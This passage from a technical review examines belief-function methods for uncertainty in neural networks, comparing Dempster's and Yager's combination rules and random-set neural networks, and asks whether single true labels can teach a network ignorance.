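A K + 1 design cannot express partial ignorance. If a photograph in a ten-class problem clearly shows either a cat or a dog, a suitable mass function might put 0.8 on {cat, dog} and 0.2 on Θ. The intervals for cat and dog are then both [0, 1], and the interval for each other class is [0, 0.2].

No choice of K + 1 masses can reproduce these intervals. The plausibility of a class is its own mass plus m(Θ), so every interval has the same width, m(Θ). For cat to have belief 0 and plausibility 1, all the mass must be on Θ, and then truck and aeroplane have plausibility 1 too.

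The network can instead put 0.4 on cat, 0.4 on dog and 0.2 on Θ. This gives the same pignistic probabilities as the suitable mass function, 0.42 for each of the two animals and 0.02 for each other class. But the interval for cat shrinks from [0, 1] to [0.4, 0.6], as if there were good evidence that the odds are nearly even.

### Zadeh's two doctors

A single output layer needs no rule of combination, but many systems have several sources of evidence. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), for example, computes a separate set of K + 1 masses for each view of an object (each kind of data about it). When sources conflict, Dempster's rule discards the conflict mass κ and rescales the rest.

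Lotfi Zadeh objected to this rescaling in 1979 and returned to the rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his best-known example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The only product not assigned to the empty set is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for the tumour. Dempster's rule divides this by 1 − κ, which is also 0.0001, giving a mass of 1 to a disease that both doctors thought very unlikely. *DSmT* objects that the result is the same however small the two masses on the tumour are, provided they are not zero.

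Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, defend Dempster's rule as an extension of Bayes' rule. They show that the two rules give identical results when all masses are on single hypotheses, the prior distribution is the first source, and each later source is a likelihood rescaled to sum to 1. Both rules treat every source as fully reliable. On that assumption, the second doctor's zero rules out meningitis and the first doctor's zero rules out concussion, so the tumour is the only diagnosis left.

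The result depends heavily on the zeros. If each doctor moves just 0.01 from the favoured disease to the one previously given zero, Dempster's rule yields about 0.497 for meningitis, 0.497 for concussion and 0.005 for the tumour, which was certain before the change. This supports the defence, because nobody should assign zero to a possibility that remains open. It also gives critics a practical argument, since few real sources are accurate enough to justify a result that changes so much after such a small adjustment.

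Xu and colleagues give a similar answer to the complaint in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* that one source can dictate the combined result. In the disputed example, the first source divides its mass among A, B and {A, B}, and the second divides its mass among C, {A, B} and Θ. The combined masses equal the first source's masses, whatever the second source's numbers. Xu and colleagues reply that the first source has ruled out C and that the second provides no information for choosing between A and B.

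Another defence of Dempster's rule is that Zadeh set up the problem badly. R. Haenni argued along these lines in 2005, and *Zadeh Example*, a guide to the R package dst, gives one reconstruction of the argument. Each doctor considers only two diseases, so the guide gives each doctor a separate list of possibilities and assumes only that at least one diagnosis is right. In this larger model, Dempster's rule assigns a mass of 0.98 to {meningitis, concussion}, and the tumour's plausibility drops to 0.02. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open. That is true, but anyone who uses a rule of combination has to choose a model first.

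Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, derived the rule from explicit assumptions, but admitted that one was strong and that he did not know when it should hold. He suggested that the proof might be more convincing for restricted families of sources, such as those that put some mass on one set and the rest on the whole set Θ. Denœux's stored neighbours are sources of this kind, but Zadeh's doctors are not, because neither doctor leaves any mass on Θ.

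### Discounting and Yager's rule

If the trouble comes from assuming that both doctors are fully reliable, one remedy is to drop that assumption before combining their opinions. Shafer's *discounting* multiplies every mass by a reliability r between 0 and 1 and adds the remaining 1 − r to Θ. With r = 0.8 for both doctors, Dempster's rule gives 0.44 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.009 to the tumour and 0.11 to Θ.

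The difficulty is knowing r. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that there is no theoretical way to decide in advance whether to trust the rule's result, and that discounting does not solve this problem when conflict stays high. Xu and colleagues agree that discounting is needed but consider Shafer's version non-probabilistic. They prefer a rule that sets aside the discounted mass for other evidence to redistribute.

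Ronald Yager proposed a remedy in 1987 that needs no reliability estimate. His rule multiplies and intersects as Dempster's does, but moves the conflict mass to Θ instead of rescaling. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* describes κ in this rule as an absolute discount added to ignorance. For the earlier pair of sources, with m1({a}) = 0.6 and m2({b}) = 0.7, Yager's rule gives

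m({a}) = 0.18, m({b}) = 0.28, m(Θ) = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54

whereas Dempster's rule gave 0.31, 0.48 and 0.21. The 0.42 is the conflict mass.

Yager's rule can lose information. It puts 0.9999 on Θ in Zadeh's example, although both doctors thought the tumour unlikely. A rule by Dubois and Prade instead assigns each conflicting product of masses to the union of the two sets that produced it. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that this rule assumes at least one source is right when the sources conflict.

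| Set of diseases | Dempster | Dempster, r = 0.8 | Yager | Dubois–Prade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {tumour} | 1 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| {meningitis} | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| {concussion} | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| {meningitis, concussion} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9801 |
| {tumour, meningitis} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| {tumour, concussion} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Θ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.9999 | 0 |

The Dubois–Prade result is arguably the most sensible, but it puts mass on pairs of classes, which a K + 1 network does not represent. Dempster's and Yager's rules never create pairs when combining masses on single classes and Θ, so they suit this network.

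The result of Yager's rule also depends on the order in which sources are combined. Suppose a third source also puts 0.6 on a and 0.4 on Θ. Combining the sources for a and b first, then the third, puts 0.50 on a. Combining the two sources for a first, then the source for b, puts only 0.25 on a. The results differ because the rule moves conflict to Θ and then treats it like any other ignorance, so a later source can shift some of that mass to a class.

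Neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's guarantees that the combined interval bounds a probability. Xu and colleagues combine a source with masses 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on H1, H2 and {H1, H2} with another that has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Dempster's rule gives H1 the interval [0.897, 0.923]. If each source first moves its mass on {H1, H2} to H1, the combined probability of H1 is 0.973, which is above that interval. It is also above the wider interval from Yager's rule, [0.70, 0.94]. Xu and colleagues conclude that the intervals are not bounds on a true probability, and they quote Dempster saying that no such probability appears in his theory.

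### Gradients through the combination rule

Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, gives a separate reason to prefer Yager's rule in neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which measure how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. If a combination rule is part of the network, the gradients pass through it.

Write m̃(A) for the total product mass that lands on A before rescaling. Dempster's rule returns m̃(A)/(1 − κ), and its derivative with respect to one of the input masses, m1(B), is

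(1/(1 − κ)) ∂m̃(A)/∂m1(B) + (m̃(A)/(1 − κ)²) ∂κ/∂m1(B)

Both terms can grow without limit as κ approaches 1. Sulc checked this with two sources that put equal mass on different classes. The largest derivative rose from 1.33 at κ = 0.25 to about 5,000 at κ = 0.9998. It grows as 1/(1 − κ) rather than 1/(1 − κ)² because m̃(A) never exceeds 1 − κ, which cancels one of the two factors.

For Yager's rule, Sulc proves that no such derivative exceeds 1 in absolute value. With the second source fixed, the rule divides each bit of mass from the first source among the output sets in fixed shares that add up to 1, and each derivative is one of those shares. A change in the first source therefore cannot produce a larger total change in the output. The theorem covers only the combination step, and the logarithm in Sulc's loss can still produce large gradients when the belief in the true class is small.

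Sulc's network has an image encoder (ResNet-18) and three output layers, or heads, that each compute evidence from the encoder's features. Each head uses the formula for K + 1 masses with W = K. The network discounts the second and third heads by learned reliabilities, then combines the three heads in a fixed order with Yager's rule. The main term of the loss is the negative logarithm of the belief in the true class. A smaller term penalises m(Θ), and another applies the logarithmic loss to each head separately.

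This network could also be trained with Dempster's rule, with 1 − κ kept at or above 10⁻⁸. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.26%, against 94.33% with Yager's rule. The direct evidence of instability comes from 200 random pairs of mass functions with an average conflict of 0.75, where gradients through Dempster's rule were about seven times as large as those through Yager's. Conflict in the trained network averaged 0.022 on CIFAR-10 and 0.144 on CIFAR-100, so instability at high conflict seems to matter little for these tasks.

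Sulc objects that the guard has no meaning in the theory and suppresses the high-conflict cases the theory is meant to handle. But Sulc's formulas suggest the guard rarely takes effect. Mass on Θ cannot conflict with anything, so 1 − κ is at least the ignorance mass of either source. With W = 10, a head's ignorance mass falls to 10⁻⁸ only when its total evidence reaches about a billion.

### Ignorance mass and human disagreement

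Sulc tested whether the ignorance mass, m(Θ), is larger for images whose labels people disagree about. CIFAR-10H contains labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network was trained on single true labels, without these human labels. The rank correlation between its ignorance mass and the entropy of the human labels was 0.278, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. Mean ignorance mass rose from 0.008 in the fifth of images with the least disagreement to 0.043 in the fifth with the most.

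The network with Dempster's rule ranked the images almost as well, with a correlation of 0.263 and overlapping error intervals. The rules differed in scale, with a mean ignorance mass of 0.044 under Yager's rule and 0.005 under Dempster's on the most contested tenth of the images. Sulc concludes that only Yager's value can be read as an amount of ignorance without recalibration. That value is larger, but the experiment does not establish that 0.044 is the correct amount, and it is low for the images that divided people most.

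The second test used the language model RoBERTa-base as the encoder and the ChaosNLI dataset, which has 100 human judgements on each of 1,514 sentence pairs. The annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.346, and mean ignorance mass was 0.076 on the most contested quarter of the pairs, against 0.036 on the least contested. But the entropy of softmax probabilities correlated more strongly, at 0.390, and energy, another softmax score, matched m(Θ) at 0.346. Sulc accepts that m(Θ) is not the best score but values it because it also supplies a belief–plausibility interval. With K + 1 masses, that interval has the same width for every class.

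All the correlations with human judgement come from a single training run, and they do not show what kind of uncertainty the network has detected. If people are evenly split over a blurred photograph, more training data may not reduce the uncertainty, so it could be aleatoric. Sulc explains the correlations by arguing that an ambiguous input makes the heads disagree and that Yager's rule adds their conflict to m(Θ). m(Θ) therefore combines conflicting and missing evidence, unless the software reports the two parts separately. The explanation also assumes that the loss does not penalize conflict, but the penalty applies to all of m(Θ), including κ.

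### Unfamiliar images and the learned discount

Sulc tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 could detect out-of-distribution images from seven other sources: CIFAR-100, house numbers, textures, handwritten digits, clothing and two kinds of random noise. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The false-positive column gives the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The values are means over five training runs, with standard deviations for AUROC.

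| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, highest probability | 94.33 | 0.653 ± 0.033 | 0.853 |
| Softmax, energy | 94.33 | 0.863 ± 0.056 | 0.345 |
| Evidential deep learning | 94.04 | 0.895 ± 0.031 | 0.337 |
| Three heads, Yager | 94.33 | 0.860 ± 0.055 | 0.342 |
| Three heads, Dempster | 94.26 | 0.912 ± 0.012 | 0.292 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 94.20 | 0.954 ± 0.002 | 0.164 |

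Dempster's rule did better than Yager's and varied less between runs. The ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks, beat both by a clear margin but needed much more computation. Evidential deep learning, which doesn't combine heads, also scored above the Yager network. Sulc computed the softmax rows from the Yager network's raw outputs instead of training a softmax network, so those rows warrant some caution. This choice may explain why the highest-probability score did so badly.

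The order in which the heads were combined had little effect in practice. Reordering them changed the output masses by 0.002 in total on CIFAR-10, and no image's predicted class changed. The prior weight W also had little effect, as the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images stayed between 0.855 and 0.866 when W varied from 1 to 100.

The learned discount had no useful effect. Sulc corrupted the features going into one head with random noise, which should have lowered that head's reliability. The network ranked the damaged head lowest in all three training runs, but every learned reliability stayed above 0.9999. Sulc suggests that heads on a shared encoder disagree too little to produce a meaningful discount, and that independent sources would be a fairer test. Shared features also conflict with the independence assumption behind Dempster's rule. Yager's rule makes the same assumption because it multiplies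 masses in the same way.

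## Random-set neural networks: outputs, targets and loss

A network with K + 1 masses can assign mass to "any class" but not to "cat or dog". *Random-Set Convolutional Neural Network (RS-CNN) for Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) presents a network that can do both, and a fuller version of the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. This *random-set neural network* has one output for each set on a limited list, the *budget*. The budget contains each individual class and some larger sets, which the designers pick before training by finding classes whose features overlap in an ordinary classifier.

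### From a photograph to probabilities

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the budget contains the three single classes and {cat, dog}. A photograph passes through a *backbone*, the part of an existing network that turns an image into a list of features. The main experiments used ResNet50, a standard image network, without its final classification layer. For the smaller data sets, two further layers of 1,024 and 512 units process the features. The output layer then computes one raw score for each set in the budget.

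The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns each set's raw score z into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the belief in that set. Each output depends only on its own raw score, so the beliefs in several overlapping sets can all be close to 1. Softmax would not work here because it makes the outputs sum to 1.

Raw scores of −0.41, −1.39, −2.20 and 1.39 give beliefs of 0.4 in cat, 0.2 in dog, 0.1 in truck and 0.8 in {cat, dog}. Möbius inversion converts these to masses. The mass of a single class equals its belief, and {cat, dog} gets 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The four masses sum to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to Θ, which has no output of its own. The sets {cat, truck} and {dog, truck} get no mass because they are not in the budget.

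Dividing each mass equally among the members of its set gives the pignistic probabilities:

BetP(cat) = 0.4 + 0.2/2 + 0.1/3 = 0.533

BetP(dog) = 0.2 + 0.2/2 + 0.1/3 = 0.333

BetP(truck) = 0.1 + 0.1/3 = 0.133

The prediction is therefore cat. The belief–plausibility interval is [0.4, 0.7] for cat, [0.2, 0.5] for dog and [0.1, 0.2] for truck. A K + 1 network could not produce these intervals because their widths differ.

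### Targets for sets

Each training photograph has one class label, say cat. An ordinary classifier has a target of 1 for cat and 0 for every other class. The random-set network has a target of 1 for every set in the budget that contains cat, and 0 for every other set in the budget. In the example, the target is 1 for {cat} and {cat, dog}, and 0 for {dog} and {truck}.

These targets are the belief values of someone who is certain that the animal is a cat. Belief in {cat, dog} is 1 only because the pair contains {cat}, which has all the mass. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on these networks, Manchingal (2025) distinguishes this encoding from label smoothing, which replaces the 1 and the 0s of a label with slightly less extreme numbers. The set targets are as definite as the original label.

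The thesis leaves out the empty set because every training input belongs to a known class, so no label could support it. An output for Θ would also be uninformative because its target would be 1 for every input. In an experiment with news articles in five categories, Manchingal and colleagues left out both sets and used the other 30.

Several outputs can have a target of 1 at once, as in multi-label classification, where one photograph may carry the labels "beach", "dog" and "sunset". In both cases each output is a separate yes-or-no prediction, but about different things. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025), which adapts the design to text generation, explains that a multi-label output is the probability that the input belongs to a particular class, whereas a random-set output indicates whether a set contains the true class. Labels such as "beach" and "dog" can also occur in almost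 any combination, but a random-set network with ten classes has only ten different target vectors, however many sets are in its budget.

### Cross-entropy over the budget

Because of this likeness, the main part of the loss is *binary cross-entropy*, the usual loss for multi-label classification. Write b(A) for the output for set A, t(A) for its target and n for the number of sets in the budget. For one training example,

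L_BCE = −(1/n) Σ [t(A) ln b(A) + (1 − t(A)) ln(1 − b(A))] over all A in the budget

An output with target 1 contributes −ln b(A) to the loss, and an output with target 0 contributes −ln(1 − b(A)). If the photograph shows a cat, the contributions are as follows.

| Set | Belief | Mass | Target | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {cat} | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.916 |
| {dog} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.223 |
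| {truck} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| {cat, dog} | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.223 |

Their average is 0.367. With the same outputs, the loss would be 0.612 if the photograph showed a dog and 1.161 if it showed a truck. Much of that difference comes from the output for {cat, dog}, which contributes 0.223 for either animal but 1.609 for a truck.

Cross-entropy does not account for which sets contain which others. For a photograph of a cat, {cat} and {cat, dog} have the same target, so equal outputs for the two sets add the same amount to the loss. Manchingal and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that the network learns the relationships between sets from patterns in the training data. The targets do contain such patterns. For a photograph of a dog, for example, the target is 0 for {cat} and 1 for {cat, dog}.

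### Penalties for invalid masses

Separate sigmoids can still produce beliefs that no mass function could. If the outputs for cat and dog were 0.7 and 0.3 while the pair stayed at 0.8, the pair would have a mass of −0.2. The full loss therefore includes two penalties. Training processes examples in batches (of 128 in these experiments), and each penalty uses an average over the batch:

M_r = average of Σ max(0, −m(A))

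M_s = max(0, (average of Σ m(A)) − 1)

L = L_BCE + α M_r + β M_s

The sums run over the sets in the budget. M_r adds up the negative masses, and M_s measures how far the total mass exceeds 1. Both are zero for the worked example taken alone, so its full loss is also 0.367.

M_s penalises a total mass above 1 but not one below it. When Θ is outside the budget, any missing mass can go to Θ as ignorance, and penalising a shortfall would push that ignorance towards zero. An excess would leave Θ with a negative mass. For instance, outputs of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.95 give masses that add up to 1.1, which would leave −0.1 for Θ. The penalty can miss such a case because the formula averages the totals over the batch before comparing them with 1, so other inputs with totals below 1 can cancel the excess.

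*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to graphs, such as citation networks, and uses a two-sided penalty, |Σ m(A) − 1|. The default budget contains every non-empty set, including Θ, so the masses should sum to exactly 1. A one-sided penalty would have no effect there, because the masses sum to the belief in Θ, which is a sigmoid output and can never exceed 1.

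### The choice of 0.001

Manchingal and colleagues set the penalty weights by testing eleven values between 0.001 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 30 sets. Accuracy was highest with both α and β at 0.001, and they report that this value also worked well with other backbones and data sets. They explain that heavier penalties can interfere with learning to classify. But 0.001 was the smallest value tested, so a smaller one, or no penalty, might have given higher accuracy. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how often the masses are invalid, which is the problem the penalties are meant to solve.

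At 0.001, the penalties are weak. Raising the output for cat from 0.4 to 0.7 and the output for dog from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the pair's mass negative, but it lowers the cross-entropy for a cat photograph from 0.367 to 0.260 and adds a penalty of only 0.0002.

The same weight also has a different effect when the budget is larger, because the formulas average the cross-entropy over the sets but sum the negative masses. With 30 outputs, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to any output is at least 33 times as large as the penalty gradient from one negative mass. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the budget has 4,000 sets, and the cross-entropy gradient can be as little as a quarter of the penalty gradient. A weight tuned on CIFAR-10 therefore may not suit ImageNet.

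Some of the predictions that Manchingal and colleagues print are clearly not valid belief functions. For a rotated image of the digit 1, the network's belief was 0.924 in {1} but only 0.825 in {1, 5}. A valid belief function never gives a set less belief than one of its subsets, and here the mass of {1, 5} would be −0.099 or lower. The conference paper described the penalties as a way to "ensure" valid masses. In the thesis, Manchingal changed this to the more accurate "promote". A repair step after training sets negative masses to zero and gives any remaining mass to Θ.

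Manchingal and colleagues also tried a stricter method, which guarantees valid masses by applying softmax to the computed masses so that they are positive and sum to 1. The method then recomputes the beliefs and adds a second cross-entropy term for them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.47%, against 93.53% with the penalties. They consider the two results close and cite earlier work in which soft constraints did as well as hard ones. But the gap is more than ten times the standard deviation of 0.09 points that they report for the penalty version, so the stricter method seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat.

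### From mass targets to belief targets

Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2022) made the first proposal in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, which has the same main title as the later thesis. They described two targets, masses and beliefs, for a network with outputs for sets of classes, but ran experiments only with masses. To keep the number of outputs small, they used four classes from each image data set, which gave 16 outputs, including one for the empty set.

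The mass target for a cat photograph is 1 for {cat} and 0 for every other set. As Manchingal and Cuzzolin acknowledged, this is just the ordinary target with extra zeros. One of the losses they tested was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With m for the target masses and m̂ for the predicted ones, it is

Σ m(A) ln(m(A)/m̂(A))

All the target mass is on {cat}, so the sum reduces to −ln m̂({cat}), the usual cross-entropy for a single true class. The larger sets then count only as additional wrong answers, which is why the networks behaved much like ordinary classifiers in training and testing.

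Another candidate was Jousselme's distance, which accounts for overlap between sets. If the truth is {cat}, the distance is 0.71 for a prediction with all its mass on {cat, dog} and 1 for a prediction with all its mass on {dog}. Manchingal and Cuzzolin left experiments with this distance and with belief targets for later. They expected belief targets to be more useful because the network could learn from them how the sets are related.

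The 2023 paper used belief targets with the budget, the cross-entropy and the two penalties, and compared belief targets with mass targets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Data | Ordinary network | Mass targets | Belief targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.33 | 99.39 | 99.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.29 | 75.98 | 77.63 |
| Intel Image (scenes) | 79.62 | 79.55 | 81.59 |
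| CIFAR-100 | 42.88 | 41.50 | 39.80 |

Belief targets helped on two data sets, made no difference on the digits, and did worse than both alternatives on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Manchingal and colleagues still concentrated on belief targets, arguing that mass targets could show their full potential only with ambiguous labels. The 2025 conference paper kept the belief targets and presented the design as a wrapper for any classifier. With a ResNet50 backbone, the random-set network was more accurate than the ordinary one on CIFAR-100 too. The May 2025 thesis extends the work to large language models and to recognising weather conditions for autonomous racing cars.

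### Converting an existing classifier

Most of an existing classifier can stay unchanged. The conversion replaces the softmax layer with sigmoid outputs for the budget, encodes each label as a list of set targets, changes the loss, and adds the arithmetic that turns beliefs into masses and probabilities. Developers can keep a pre-trained backbone and train only the final layers. For the news articles, Manchingal and colleagues put 30 sigmoid outputs on a small version of the language model BERT and fine-tuned the whole network for ten passes through the data. Their method of choosing a budget requires features from a trained classifier.

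They report the following numbers of parameters, in millions, for networks that classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Backbone | Softmax | Random-set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, pre-trained | 2.62 | 2.69 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.7 | 37.0 |
| VGG16 | 15.11 | 15.12 |
| Inception V3 | 31.21 | 31.22 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 7.71 | 7.72 |
| ViT-Base-16 | 9.52 | 9.53 |

The increase is small because only the output layer grows. If the layer before it has 512 units, each extra output needs 512 weights and one constant, so 20 extra sets add 10,260 parameters. This matches the difference of 0.01 million in the last four rows. The larger differences in the first two rows must have another cause. The ResNet50 figures appear to count only the layers added on top, since ResNet50 itself has about 25.6 million parameters.

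A larger budget requires more parameters. ResNet50 produces 2,048 features, so connecting 3,000 extra outputs directly to them, as an ImageNet classifier might, would add about 6.1 million parameters.

### Comparison with Bayesian networks and ensembles

A random-set network has a single fixed set of weights and produces a belief function in one forward pass. Unlike a Bayesian neural network, it needs neither a prior over weights nor sampling, and unlike an ensemble, it requires training only one network.

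Manchingal and colleagues measured training time on CIFAR-10 and prediction time per image. Their comparison included two Bayesian methods (LB-BNN and FSVI), an ensemble of five networks, and an epistemic neural network (ENN), which they also class as an ensemble method.

| Method | Training (minutes) | Prediction (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 85 | 1.91 |
| Random-set network | 113 | 1.91 |
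| LB-BNN | 108 | 7.11 |
| ENN | 712 | 3.10 |
| FSVI | 1,518 | 340 |
| Deep ensemble | 427 | 13,164 |

The random-set network took a third longer to train than the ordinary one but was just as fast at prediction. LB-BNN trained slightly faster than the random-set network, so the random-set network does not save training time over every Bayesian method. The ensemble took 13 seconds to make a prediction, but five passes through an ordinary network should take about 10 milliseconds, so most of that time probably comes from the implementation rather than the method.

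A random-set network needs no prior over its weights, but its designers still make prior assumptions when they choose the budget and the penalty weights. Manchingal and Cuzzolin called designs of this type *target-level* because they represent uncertainty only in the outputs. They wrote that the full generality of their approach would require a *parameter-level* design, with an uncertainty measure over the weights. Because a random-set network has only one set of weights, it cannot measure ignorance by the spread of predictions, as Bayesian networks and ensembles do, so it has to learn during training when to put mass on larger sets.

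## Whether single true labels can teach a network ignorance

Manchingal and colleagues want the mass on larger sets to express the ignorance that comes from small or unrepresentative training data. But every training label names exactly one class, so no example has ignorance as its target. For any given input, expected cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs form an ordinary probability vector, with no mass on sets of two or more classes. A trained network therefore puts mass on such sets only where it departs from this optimum, and these departures need not reflect ignorance.

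### The outputs that minimise the loss

Take one input x and one set A in the budget, and let p_A be the probability, given x, that A contains the true class. The target for A is then 1 with probability p_A and 0 otherwise. If the network outputs b, the expected cross-entropy is

−p_A ln b − (1 − p_A) ln(1 − b)

The derivative with respect to b is (b − p_A) / (b(1 − b)), so the minimum is at b = p_A. The best output for each set is the probability that the true class is in it.

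These probabilities are additive because each input has exactly one true class. So the best output for {cat, dog} is p_cat + p_dog, and Möbius inversion gives the pair a mass of (p_cat + p_dog) − p_cat − p_dog = 0. For a set of n classes, inversion multiplies each class's probability by an alternating sum that equals (1 − 1)^(n−1), which is 1 for a single class and 0 for every larger set.

When cat and dog are known to be equally likely, the best outputs are 0.5 for each class and 1 for the pair, so the pair gets no mass. The loss is lowest at these values however little the network has learned. Outputs of 0.01 for each class and 0.99 for the pair would express close to complete ignorance between the two animals. But if half the labels are "cat", the average loss on each single-class output is then 2.31, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5.

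This optimum is an ordinary probability vector, which has no negative masses and sums to 1, so the penalties for invalid masses do not change it, and guaranteeing valid masses would not either. Labels that name sets of classes would change it, but these networks train on single true labels.

### Where mass on larger sets comes from

Limited data can lead a network to put mass on sets of several classes only through imperfect fitting or through the way the network generalises to new inputs. Suppose the training set contains the same photograph several times with different labels. A network that fits these labels perfectly outputs, for each set, the fraction of labels in that set. These fractions add up like probabilities, so no mass is left for larger sets. One "cat" label and one "dog" label give 0.5 for {cat}, 0.5 for {dog} and 1 for {cat, dog}, and a thousand of each give the same values.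 If no photograph appears twice, a perfect fit puts a mass of 1 on each photograph's own label.

A network that fits its labels imperfectly is still constrained. Each output has a constant term, whose gradient is the average difference between the output and its target. This average is close to zero once training has settled, so the mean output for {cat, dog} over the training set is about the share of cats plus the share of dogs. The mean outputs for the two single classes add up to about the same total. Before any repair, the pair's mass therefore averages about zero over the training set, apart from a small effect of the penalties. If the mass is positive for some training photographs, it must be negative for others.

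The invalid beliefs for the rotated 1 are an error of this kind, and such errors can be as large as the masses. For an altered image of a 3, the belief was 0.772 in {3, 5} but only 0.620 in {3, 5, 6}. This gap of 0.152 exceeds the largest mass the network gave to any pair of digits for the image, 0.134.

Setting negative masses to zero turns these errors into apparent ignorance. Suppose the outputs for cat, dog and the pair have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the correct mass of the pair is zero. The computed mass then has a standard deviation of 0.087. After the repair step, its average is 0.035 because only the positive errors remain. The penalty on negative masses also biases the mass upward during training, though weakly.

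More outputs mean more errors of this kind. On CIFAR-10, the average credal width for familiar images was 0.048 with the full power set and 0.007 with 30 sets, although both networks trained on the same data. The difference could come from fitting errors or from the full power set giving the network more ways to represent ignorance.

The training data do not directly constrain the outputs for unfamiliar inputs, so these outputs can be wrong in either direction. An untrained network has raw scores near zero, so its belief in every set is near 0.5. The mass of {cat, dog} is then 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, which the repair step sets to zero. With three classes, the single-class masses add up to 1.5, so no mass is left for Θ and the output indicates no ignorance, even though the network has learned nothing.

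The opposite can happen when a photograph has none of the features that the network associates with its classes. Outputs of 0.05 each for cat, dog and truck and 0.10 for {cat, dog} leave a mass of 0.85 for Θ, which is sensible. But the output for the pair contributes nothing to this result, since a network with only the three single-class sigmoids would give Θ the same mass.

Set mass would track ignorance only if the departures from the optimum were positive and large where training data are scarce, shrank as similar examples were added, and stayed near zero where plentiful data show that the classes are equally likely. The loss guarantees none of this, although a particular network might behave that way.

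### The same problem in Dirichlet networks

Theorists have studied this problem mostly for evidential deep learning, where a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over probability vectors. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, set two requirements for a suitable loss. First, as the sample grows, the expected uncertainty of the best-fitting distribution should never rise and should at some point fall. Second, with unlimited data, the distribution should shrink to a point at the true probabilities.

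Many of these losses average an ordinary loss, such as squared error, over probability vectors drawn from the predicted distribution. The loss at the mean vector is never higher than this average, so spreading the distribution around its mean can't reduce the loss. The best prediction is therefore a distribution concentrated at a single point, regardless of how many examples the network has seen.

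Adding a penalty for distance from the uniform distribution can prevent this collapse, but Bengs and colleagues proved that it fails if its weight λ is too low, which still gives complete certainty, or too high, which leaves uncertainty that unlimited data cannot remove. They did not rule out a range of weights in between, though they argue that tighter bounds could narrow it. A flat distribution is also hard to interpret. For a fair coin, a concentrated distribution has little advantage over a flat one, so a flat one may mean only "knowing the prediction does not matter".

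They also simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the spread of the best distribution on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for the uniform distribution. Without a penalty, the spread was 0 after both 10 and 100,000 tosses. Between 10 and 100,000 tosses, it fell from 7.4 to 1.6 with λ = 0.1, and from 10.0 to 4.9 with λ = 10. The amount of uncertainty therefore depends heavily on λ, the penalty's weight, which somebody has to choose. But with a penalty, the spread still shrank as data increased, at about the rate of an ordinary Bayesian posterior. The figures match a penalty applied once to the whole data set, whereas the theorems concern a penalty applied to every example, which more data cannot outweigh. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that the amount of uncertainty is arbitrary than that the uncertainty never vanishes.

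*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether any other loss could do better. Its proof contains a simple reason to doubt it. Suppose one forecaster has tossed a coin thousands of times and is sure it is fair, while another has never tossed it and considers every bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5. The loss compares a report with the result of a single toss, so both forecasters expect the same loss from any given report. The same reports are therefore best for both, and no loss can make each forecaster's honest report their only best choice.

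Under certain conditions, the formal theorem also rules out losses for which an honest report only ties for best. This seems too strong as printed, because with two classes the squared error of the mean forecast meets the first set of conditions, and an honest report does minimise it. However, the argument about the two forecasters does not depend on the theorem, and it supports the conclusion of Bengs and colleagues that this kind of learning requires a prior.

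A more exact account of what these networks learn comes from Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They showed that several losses with different motivations are equivalent, and that each fits the network to a fixed target. With a uniform prior, the target for input x is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

α_i = 1 + ν p_i(x)

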